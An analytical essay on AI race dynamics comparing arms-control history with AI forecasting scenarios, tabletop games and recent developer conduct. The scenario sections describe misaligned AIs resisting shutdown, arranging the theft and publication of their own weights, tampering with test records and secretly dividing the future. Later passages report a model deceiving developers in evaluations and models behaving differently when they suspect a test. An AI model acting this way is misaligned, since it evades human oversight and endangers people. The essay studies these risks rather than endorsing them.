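After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued the large naval programmes they had begun during it, and Britain struggled to keep up. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, US secretary of state Charles Evans Hughes proposed that all three stop at once, scrap 66 capital ships and build no more for ten years. He based each navy's allowance on its existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Harding and Hughes, 1921).

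Douglas, in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, explains that the US Navy's General Board started from what the navy needed, which would have meant a bigger fleet. Two other officials suggested using existing strength as the basis instead. The resulting plan gave the United States, Britain and Japan capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3.

Unfinished ships helped the United States get better terms at the Washington Conference. 1914-1918-Online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) reports that the Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at a ratio of 147 to 100 to 70.5. By that count, the treaty raised the American share of the three navies' combined strength from about 31 to 38 percent, cut Britain's from 46 to 38 percent, and left Japan's at 22 or 23 percent.

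Britain accepted parity because it expected to come third if the race continued. This resembles the proposal in the 2017 forum discussion that AIs should settle on the terms a race would have produced, without racing. The case is also the best historical evidence in favour of racing, since the United States gained parity partly through ships it had not finished. Its wealth mattered too. According to *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), Japan had recently been spending nearly half of its national revenue on its navy, and the United States less than a tenth. But to gain parity, the United States had to stop its building programme. Hughes's plan included scrapping six American battle cruisers and seven battleships still under construction, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

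Japan's navy calculated that it needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy had reached much the same conclusion, so the American delegation insisted on 60 percent. Japan accepted that ratio after the United States and Britain let it keep a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and promised not to fortify their Pacific possessions further. Without stronger bases, the American fleet would have more difficulty fighting near Japan, so Japan gained some of the security it had wanted from extra ships.

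The treaty also shifted the competition to other types of warship. France refused to limit submarines to the level that others proposed, and the treaty did not cap the total tonnage of submarines or cruisers. It let the powers convert some of the hulls due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers. Japanese officers who resented the ratio began to challenge it in 1930, and Japan had left the treaty system by the end of 1936.

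### Missile defence and multiple warheads

When the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, the United States was developing two systems it could have traded. Safeguard would shoot down incoming missiles. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRV) would let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The United States agreed to limit missile defence and kept MIRV.

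The Soviet government rejected limits on missile defence in 1967, but in 1972 it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side two sites with up to 100 launchers each. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, Cooper (2025) thinks the American programmes, including MIRV, helped change Soviet minds. Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, wants the United States to build up again to gain leverage over Russia and China.

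Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, is more sceptical. Safeguard survived a 1969 Senate vote by 51 to 50, and Soviet leaders probably knew how little support it had. They may also have doubted that missile defences were affordable or would work. American officials shared some of these doubts. *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972) concedes that Congress would not have approved the full system under any circumstances, and that a four-site version drew support mainly as a bargaining chip. The United States therefore gave up little that it could have built. If Safeguard did influence the Soviet Union, it was because Soviet leaders could not be sure that Congress would cancel it anyway.

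The same notes list it as an advantage that the agreements did not affect MIRV. The American lead lasted only about five years. According to an official history by the US Department of Defense, Soviet missiles could lift heavier loads, and once they carried multiple accurate warheads, they began to threaten the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. *Salt I*, an evaluation written several years after the talks, judges that their main shortcoming was failing to restrain offensive weapons, especially by banning MIRVs while that was still possible.

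Delay made a ban harder because of how the two sides checked each other. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) describes how both sides relied on satellites to verify the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles and promised not to interfere with them. Satellites can show how many missile silos exist but not how many warheads are inside each missile, just as inspectors who count chips can miss a better algorithm.

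Cooper's most persuasive evidence that relative strength shapes negotiations comes from proposals to freeze nuclear arsenals. In 1967 the United States was ahead and proposed a freeze. The Soviet Union was catching up, so it refused and suggested equal cuts. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead and favoured a freeze, while the United States was building up and wanted equal cuts. A leading AI developer that offers to freeze everyone's compute should expect a fast-growing rival to refuse for the same reason.

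### NATO's missiles in Europe

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach NATO countries in Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision. It would station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and in the meantime seek a treaty limiting such missiles on both sides. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union eliminated its own missiles.

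The threat did not produce a deal before the deadline. The Soviet Union encouraged protests in Western Europe and left the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983. The National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* adds that the decision worsened relations from the start and that some in Moscow felt it left them with nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan.

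Soviet leaders agreed in January 1985 to resume talks with the United States. In December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors visit its bases and factories.

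Former American officials whom Cooper interviewed say the deployments were essential. They think Soviet leaders had counted on protests to stop the missiles and negotiated seriously only after that failed. Woolf gives at least as much credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985 and wanted to reduce the burden of military spending. Cooper points out that the Soviet Union had agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev took power, and suggests that the expense of the arms race may have helped him rise.

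Cooper's timing argument explains why the talks resumed better than it explains how they ended. Gorbachev made the decisive concessions between October 1986 and June 1987, and nobody knows whether another Soviet leader would have made them. The officials who praise the deployments also helped carry out the policy. The missiles clearly gave the United States something to trade, but the two years after they arrived suggest this was not enough without a Soviet leader who wanted a deal. Granieri notes in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that few people at the time predicted the outcome.

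Talks on long-range weapons are weaker evidence that a build-up wins better terms. US defence spending rose by 34 percent between 1981 and 1986, yet Woolf finds no progress in those talks in that period. The talks took nine years to produce the START treaty of 1991, partly because negotiators had to agree on how to count new American weapons.

In START II, the United States won excellent terms from a weak opponent but could not make them last. A nearly bankrupt Russia signed the treaty in 1993 and agreed to eliminate its heaviest missiles, as the United States had wanted for 20 years. Russian officials soon complained that they could not afford to reshape their forces to fit the terms. The treaty never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Russia kept the missiles and planned a ten-warhead replacement.

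### What made a build-up tradable

In each successful case, the side that was building up made a serious offer to stop, its rival could check whether it had stopped, and the build-up was reversible.

| Build-up | Serious offer to stop | Rival could check | Reversible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German fleet | Only in return for neutrality | Mostly, despite fears of secret building | Politically difficult | No deal |
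| US fleet, 1921 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Parity with Britain |
| Safeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limits on both sides |
| MIRV | No | Barely | Difficult after testing | Soviet Union caught up |
| NATO missiles | Yes | Yes, with inspectors on site | Yes | Both sides destroyed theirs |

These conditions do not guarantee a deal. Churchill's naval holiday met all three and still failed, because the Kaiser and Tirpitz did not want to trade. The sample of cases is also small and biased. Woolf complains that supporters of bargaining chips start with a successful treaty and look back for the spending that preceded it, which leaves out build-ups that achieved nothing. Hayes, an early critic, warned in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* that such build-ups can lead to an arms race.

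A good bargaining chip is hard to design because its owner must be willing both to build it and to give it up. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* examines this contradiction in NATO's position in 1979, when member governments declared that they needed the new missiles but were unwilling to rule out trading them all away. A developer can easily convince rivals that it will build more compute, since it has customers for it, but will find it much harder to convince them that it would give the compute up.

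### How far the comparison goes

Ships and missiles are expensive to keep, so both sides save money by scrapping them. Churchill estimated that his last offer would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. By contrast, a developer that switched off a data centre after a deal would lose the income from it, which makes a build-up of compute harder to reverse.

A merger would also reward strength differently from the historical bargains. The United States got the INF Treaty by agreeing to destroy its missiles, whereas a values handshake would reward each party for the strength it still had when the systems merged. Each would therefore have a reason to keep building until then. The Washington ratio is the closest precedent, because it turned relative strength into a fixed allowance. If the powers had announced a year in advance that they would count unfinished ships,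 each would have had a reason to start more.

None of these states merged, and they could leave their treaties, as Japan and Russia did. A party to a merger would hand over its resources and could not take them back. The merger's terms would therefore be more durable than those of START II, but a human-aligned side that accepted a bad deal while weak could not withdraw once it was stronger.

A battleship also doesn't acquire goals of its own. Germany spent money and lost goodwill by building Tirpitz's fleet, but there was no chance that the fleet would turn against Germany. These cases therefore provide no evidence of how much haste lowers the chance that an AI is aligned.

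## Scenarios in which aligned and misaligned AIs strike a deal

The only detailed accounts of advanced AIs bargaining over the future are fictional. Some are scenarios that forecasters work out month by month. Others come from tabletop exercises in which people play governments and AI companies. According to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), such games can help people understand plausible futures and critical decisions, and can reveal gaps in research.

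A scenario's writer must settle details that a formula leaves out, such as who tells the humans about a deal and which hardware enforces it. But a scenario can't show how likely its ending is. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance of happening as told.

### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In October 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has an AI, Agent-4, that makes AI research go 70 times faster. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings.

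In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4's successor and the Chinese AI, both misaligned, build a joint AI that combines their goals, and humanity does not survive. This is a full merger, but OpenBrain's lead gives humans no share in it because the leading AI does not serve them.

In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, which reasons in English so that people can read its thoughts. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without being noticed. It makes research only about 20 times faster, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

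OpenBrain regains its leverage when the US president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share.

China's leaders are just as alarmed, because they fear that the American lead will become insurmountable. They seek a mutual slowdown and consider going to war if they can't get one. Engineers on both sides think they could verify a treaty, but the two governments reach no agreement because neither wants to be seen giving in.

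The American lead also makes the Chinese AI more dangerous. DeepCent suspects that its system is misaligned, but slowing down would put it further behind, so it chooses a quick alignment method that doesn't reduce performance. The method fails, and OpenBrain's AI therefore has to bargain with a misaligned AI that American pressure helped produce.

By February 2028, OpenBrain has an aligned AI that speeds up research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's. It presents the president with three options: hold back and be overtaken, race until the United States can defeat China, or make a deal. The president chooses to race. In this story, the United States has leverage that could have secured a good deal, but having it makes the country less interested in making one.

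In *AI 2027*, the AIs make the deal themselves in July 2028. China's AI, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to OpenBrain's Safer-4 that it is misaligned and asks what Safer-4 will offer for its help. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and will even let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few extra percent of those resources. A note in the scenario compares how they set the split to a game-theoretic calculation. The two AIs then design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the bargain, along with chips that can run nothing else.

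As in a values handshake, the AIs' relative strength determines the terms of this deal, but each AI keeps its own goals and takes its own territory. The human share belongs mainly to one group of humans, because Safer-4 plans to settle space with Americans and their allies. Safer-4 reports the whole deal to the White House, while DeepCent-2 shows its own government only a decoy peace treaty. In 2030 the AIs help overthrow that government.

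The ending depends on OpenBrain producing an aligned AI within about three months of the vote. *AI 2027* calls its technical assumptions about alignment optimistic, and describes the slowdown ending as a forecast of how humans might stay in control, not a plan to follow. Scott Alexander, who proposed the 60-40 rule in 2018, co-wrote the scenario, so it isn't independent support for the idea of values handshakes.

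### A weaker side that gets three quarters

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, later admitted another flaw in the slowdown ending, where Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a fight. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario of competing AIs, Agent-4 resists. It uses its role in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China, the copy forms an alliance with another misaligned AI, later called Deep-2. The alliance holds because neither AI can seize power alone.

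After the US government shuts down Agent-4 at OpenBrain, copies that have escaped publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough compute can run it. Agent-4 then offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. It gains control of drones and missiles through these governments, and it also helps terrorist groups make biological weapons.

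The two AIs can use this destructive capacity either to take over or to bargain. They expect their 10 percent chance of a takeover to fall, because the United States has far more compute and is quickly improving Elara-3, so they escalate the crisis now. An Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American AI development continues. When the United States retaliates only against Iran's drones, the two AIs offer Elara-3 a settlement. It would give Deep-2 50 percent of space, Agent-4 25 percent, and Elara-3 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

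The weaker side acts before its rival pulls further ahead, as in Powell's commitment problem. It also has less to lose than the humans because it expects to become irrelevant if it waits.

Elara-3's aversion to risk doesn't fully explain why it accepts so little. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, and losing would leave humans with one unit out of 10,000. On Forethought's logarithmic scale, if war destroys nothing, Elara-3 should refuse any share below about 40 percent. It should accept 25 percent only if winning would leave humans with less than about 60 percent of the total. A war on Earth would not destroy any galaxies, so to justify accepting 25 percent, the deaths would have to matter as much to Elara-3 as losing about 40 percent of space.

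That is believable for an AI that cares about the people alive today, and it suggests that protecting them would improve its terms. Vaccines, air defences and secure military software would make the other side's threats less frightening. A better chance of winning would also help. If Elara-3 still counted the harm of war as a 40 percent loss but had a 99 percent chance of winning, it should refuse anything below about 55 percent. This is a real argument for more compute, but in the scenario the prospect of such an advantage also drives the other AIs to act.

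### What alignment costs and what it brings

Like Carlsmith, AI Futures Project expects a misaligned AI to gain from ignoring rules that an aligned AI must follow. It adds that a misaligned AI can act without waiting for people's permission and can exploit any field where attack is easier than defence, while an aligned AI has learned to avoid harm.

An aligned AI has the advantage that its claims about itself are true. When the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, Agent-4 makes the results ambiguous by tampering with its own records, but it can't look trustworthy enough to survive. The aligned AI can also win human support, which brings resources. Elara-3's developer falls behind partly because it keeps its AI's reasoning readable for longer than its competitors do. It also uses 7 percent of its compute for safety, compared with OpenBrain's 3 percent. The president later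 transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elara-3's developer because its AI looks safer.

In this story, caution eventually brings more leverage than speed. This outcome depends on a government being able to tell which AI is safer and being willing to act on that knowledge. The scenario's main writer, Steven, admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

Under the settlement, it takes almost a year to make enough chips that run only Consensus-1, the same kind of enforcer as in *AI 2027*. Until then, the world has to shut down about 90 percent of its AI compute and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies have to keep hidden compute below 5 percent of the total. Even afterwards, the AIs are not entirely confident that Consensus-1 will honour their bargain.

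The similar endings of the two scenarios are weak evidence that real AIs would settle this way. Steven tried an ending without Consensus-1, ran into problems and borrowed the idea from *AI 2027*. Steven also thought the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have followed.

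### Whether such AIs could cooperate

Gatlen, a forum writer who responded to *AI 2027*, finds its race ending implausible because the two AIs would struggle to build a joint successor. The weaker AI couldn't easily tell whether the stronger one was deceiving it about the design. The work could take so long that people noticed or another developer produced something better. The AIs would also have to separate their values from the rest of their networks and combine those values. Gatlen gives about a 90 percent chance that this would take more than a year, but describes such figures as intuition.

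The last difficulty doesn't arise when the AIs divide space, as they do in the slowdown ending and the 2026 scenario, but they still have to trust the enforcer. Gatlen argues that Agent-4 would hesitate to hand power even to a successor it had designed alone, because it couldn't be sure the successor shared its goals. A successor designed with a rival would presumably be harder to trust.

Gatlen suggests a lottery as an alternative. Suppose a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, while the stronger one would win 40 percent of the time and the weaker one 10 percent. They could instead agree to delete one of themselves at random, with an 80 percent chance that the stronger one survives. The Nash bargaining solution would give the weaker AI better odds than this, because a fight would destroy so much.

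| | Wins a fight | Wins Gatlen's lottery | Share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| Weaker AI | 10% | 20% | 35% |

The shares are based on the assumption that both AIs have linear values. The lottery avoids the need to combine values, but the loser still has to accept deletion. Gatlen doubts that either AI could guarantee this without first gaining the power to delete the other.

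### What people do in tabletop games

Tabletop exercises can show how people handle a race before AIs are capable of making deals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies, and compete to develop AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

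Players generally tried to gather researchers, data and compute. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Players made few agreements to slow down or build AI jointly, and they tended to defect from them. The defectors usually included at least one team with substantial research capacity. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered the winning team a chance to delay its AI because of immediate safety concerns, and no team took it. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to race first and use the lead for safety later.

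Games went better when governments coordinated or when players paused development before reaching the most powerful systems. The facilitators also came to think that a good outcome often requires states to agree beforehand that each will keep its autonomy, whoever finishes first. Such an agreement would give the side in second place less reason to attack, as would the early division of resources that Forethought proposes.

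They observed that in Intelligence Rising, public military build-ups sometimes seemed less destabilising than secret build-ups of hacking power. This doesn't fit the rocket experiment described above, in which hiding weapons prevented most strikes. The effect of secrecy may depend on what the hidden weapon does, since hackers in the game could steal the leader's AI and suddenly change who was ahead.

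These findings are the impressions of three facilitators, and the rules influenced the results. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, and let companies race ahead unless governments intervened. At the end of a game, a dice roll usually determined whether each powerful AI was safe, and a single unsafe one led to a bad ending. The game therefore provides no evidence about whether a misaligned AI would bargain.

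### The slowdown that the forecasters recommend

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives each country time to make its systems safe without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

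According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in different countries would develop AI slowly under a verified agreement. They would share everything except their models' weights, so outsiders could check their work. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, add that the deal would ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster, and would keep the process reversible.

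In the two earlier scenarios, AIs secretly divide the future after becoming too powerful to ignore. Under Plan A, people negotiate before superintelligence exists, and they aim never to face a misaligned AI strong enough to demand a share. If they succeed, humans won't need leverage over such an AI. But in *AI 2027*, the two governments fail to agree on this kind of mutual slowdown, even though their engineers think they can verify it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

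The plan could also leave both countries well equipped to race if it collapsed. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader noted that Plan A limits improvements in algorithms and lets most progress come from additional compute. A supporter of the plan also liked an alternative that would restrict compute and let algorithms improve more freely, and thought it might buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. The alternative would leave each country with less hardware to use against the other.

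A critic in the same discussion worried that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which inspections of large data centres would miss. The critic wanted to restrict the publication of AI research and have China and the United States station officials in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if both governments learned of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. The agreement would then last only if both feared misalignment enough not to run it, even while suspecting that the other already had.

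## How AI developers and governments behave now

Leading AI developers now say publicly that the industry should slow down, and several add that no company can do it alone. Their actions in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on whether rivals respond to one another's choices, what developers lose by holding back, and whether they can tell that their AI is aligned.

### Why developers say they stay at the frontier

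Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, justifies the company's position at the frontier by the influence it brings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, which should push its competitors to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that when many actors can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it.

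Revenue is another reason. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Developers and officials also appeal to national rivalry. Amodei, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, warned that authoritarian governments could build models "more powerful than those built by the US". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the White House has endorsed the competition because it doesn't want to lose the American lead over China.

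A company that wants customers, a say in safety standards or a national lead has reason to stay at the frontier even if AI systems never bargain with one another. Persuading developers that mergers are unlikely would therefore probably not slow them down. The argument for staying at the frontier to influence safety standards resembles the merger argument, since in both a strong position today secures better terms later. They also share a weakness, because every rival that trusts its own intentions can reason the same way.

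### What it would cost to stop buying compute

A developer that stopped buying compute while its rivals continued could soon lose leverage. If two developers have equal compute and one stops buying while the other doubles its stock, the first developer's share of their combined compute falls from a half to a third. If its chance of winning a conflict falls by the same amount, and a conflict would destroy 20 percent of everything, its share of future resources under the share formula falls from 50 percent to 37 percent. If the developer has an 80 percent chance of building an aligned AI when it stops buying, the break-even test favors stopping if continuing would reduce that chance below about 59 percent with linear values, or about 77 percent with logarithmic ones.

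It is hard to tell whether developers buy chips because their rivals do. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. A company growing that fast would need more compute even if it had no competitors. But Mowshowitz also estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could pay for that only if it kept growing rapidly, so it would find it hard to slow down even if its rivals agreed to. German shipyards similarly made it hard to slow the building of Tirpitz's fleet.

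### Safety rules that depend on rivals

There is clearer evidence of mirroring in the developers' safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, and said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

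If OpenAI stayed more careful than the rival it was responding to, a rival with the same rule would have no grounds to lower its own standards further. Two developers that followed the rule would therefore not keep lowering each other's standards, although a third without it could lower the standards of both. The condition about overall risk is less reassuring, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may seem to add little risk. Similarly, a player who is certain that its rival will deploy has no reason to hold back.

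Anthropic changed its safety rules before any particular rival forced it to. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, dates from 2023. GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February.

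Anthropic said it narrowed its safety pledge because, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). That could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive also questioned making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed similar concerns.

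By contrast, when one lab slows down alone in Gan's model of three racing labs, the other two slow down somewhat too, and the risk of catastrophe falls. But the labs in the model are identical. If the lab that pauses is also the most careful, its rivals could gain customers and researchers while taking greater risks, as Anthropic fears. The model is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it.

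### Support for slowing down together

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

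AI developers say they would slow down if the others did. This fits the trust dilemma described by Katzke and Futerman better than the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If what the developers say is true, they mainly need assurance that the others will slow down too, which inspections could provide.

A company that meant to keep racing could endorse the same proposal, though. A call to slow down can also serve the leader's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked for the race to slow down. The superpowers each favoured a nuclear freeze when they were ahead, for much the same reason. However, Karpf reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Competitors would have had less reason to welcome the proposal if they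 saw it only as a way to preserve Anthropic's lead.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will do the rest of what Amodei proposed only if the whole industry does. Huamani and Chan list international competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Donald Trump among the obstacles to a joint slowdown.

### The model that OpenAI held back

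OpenAI gave up more two weeks later. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought OpenAI deserved credit for the decision but should not have been the one to make it.

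The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event. But OpenAI already had a strong product on sale. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

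This is a single case of mild restraint. OpenAI cancelled a release but kept its chips, and said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. It gave up some sales and publicity, but little of the leverage that would matter in a merger. A company further behind, or one that held back for a year, could lose much more.

OpenAI's motives are also unclear. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI might have cancelled it for commercial reasons alone. Jackson describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had targeted outside organisations, which gave the company another reason to avoid a new scandal. This resembles the cooperation that Askell and colleagues describe, in which companies keep competing but customers and regulators penalise carelessness.

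The decision also left GPT-6 Astra on sale, and that model had safety problems of its own.

### Whether a developer can tell that its AI is aligned

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to Jackson's account of the findings, the model used fake identities to deceive software developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and sent malicious code to open-source projects.

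The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the results hard to interpret. It might have attacked because it thought nothing was at stake, and it might behave better in reality. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had stated were real.

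Good results would be just as hard to interpret, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. If a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no misconduct, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of misconduct is below about 0.3 percent. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs and behaved well in them only for that reason, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. From 40 clean runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 7 percent. If suspecting a test makes no difference to the model's behaviour, all 1,000 runs count, but the developer can't tell which is true from the number of clean runs.

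The break-even test requires much more precision than this. With logarithmic values, a fall of two or three percentage points in the alignment probability can make racing the worse choice. That is the probability that an AI would serve human interests once it had great power, which no existing test measures directly. A developer could therefore race and lose more in alignment than it gained in leverage without seeing any sign of this in its test results.

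### The dispute over Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement objects that Anthropic is hurrying to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though the company warns that people could lose control of such systems and that power could end up in few hands. It also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

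*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that people who disagree on almost everything had recognised the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This criticism applies to any developer that races on humanity's behalf, because such a developer is judging its own intentions. The signatories include researchers who think AI could destroy humanity and accelerationists who want it built as fast as possible, so their agreement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for slowing down.

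When the regulation advocate Nathan Calvin asked in October why people should trust Anthropic, Amodei replied that the company's strategy had always been the race to the top, in which building frontier AI responsibly raises the standard for others (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review). Anthropic can also point out that it has been open about the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still plays the danger down.

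Anthropic's supporters and critics disagree about how it affects its rivals. If competitors would build the same systems just as quickly without it, its presence does little to speed up development and may improve their standards. But if its progress makes them hurry, it helps create the danger it warns about. There is some evidence for both views. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifices, but judges that it could be the best available developer and still fall short of what is needed. A company that gains customers whenever a rival delays a model also makes delay more expensive for that rival.

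Whether Anthropic would use its leverage for humanity depends partly on its legal structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, while a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that reading is right, whether Anthropic used what it won in a merger for humanity would depend largely on people who own part of the company.

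The share sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### What the White House accord restrains

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know all the standards.

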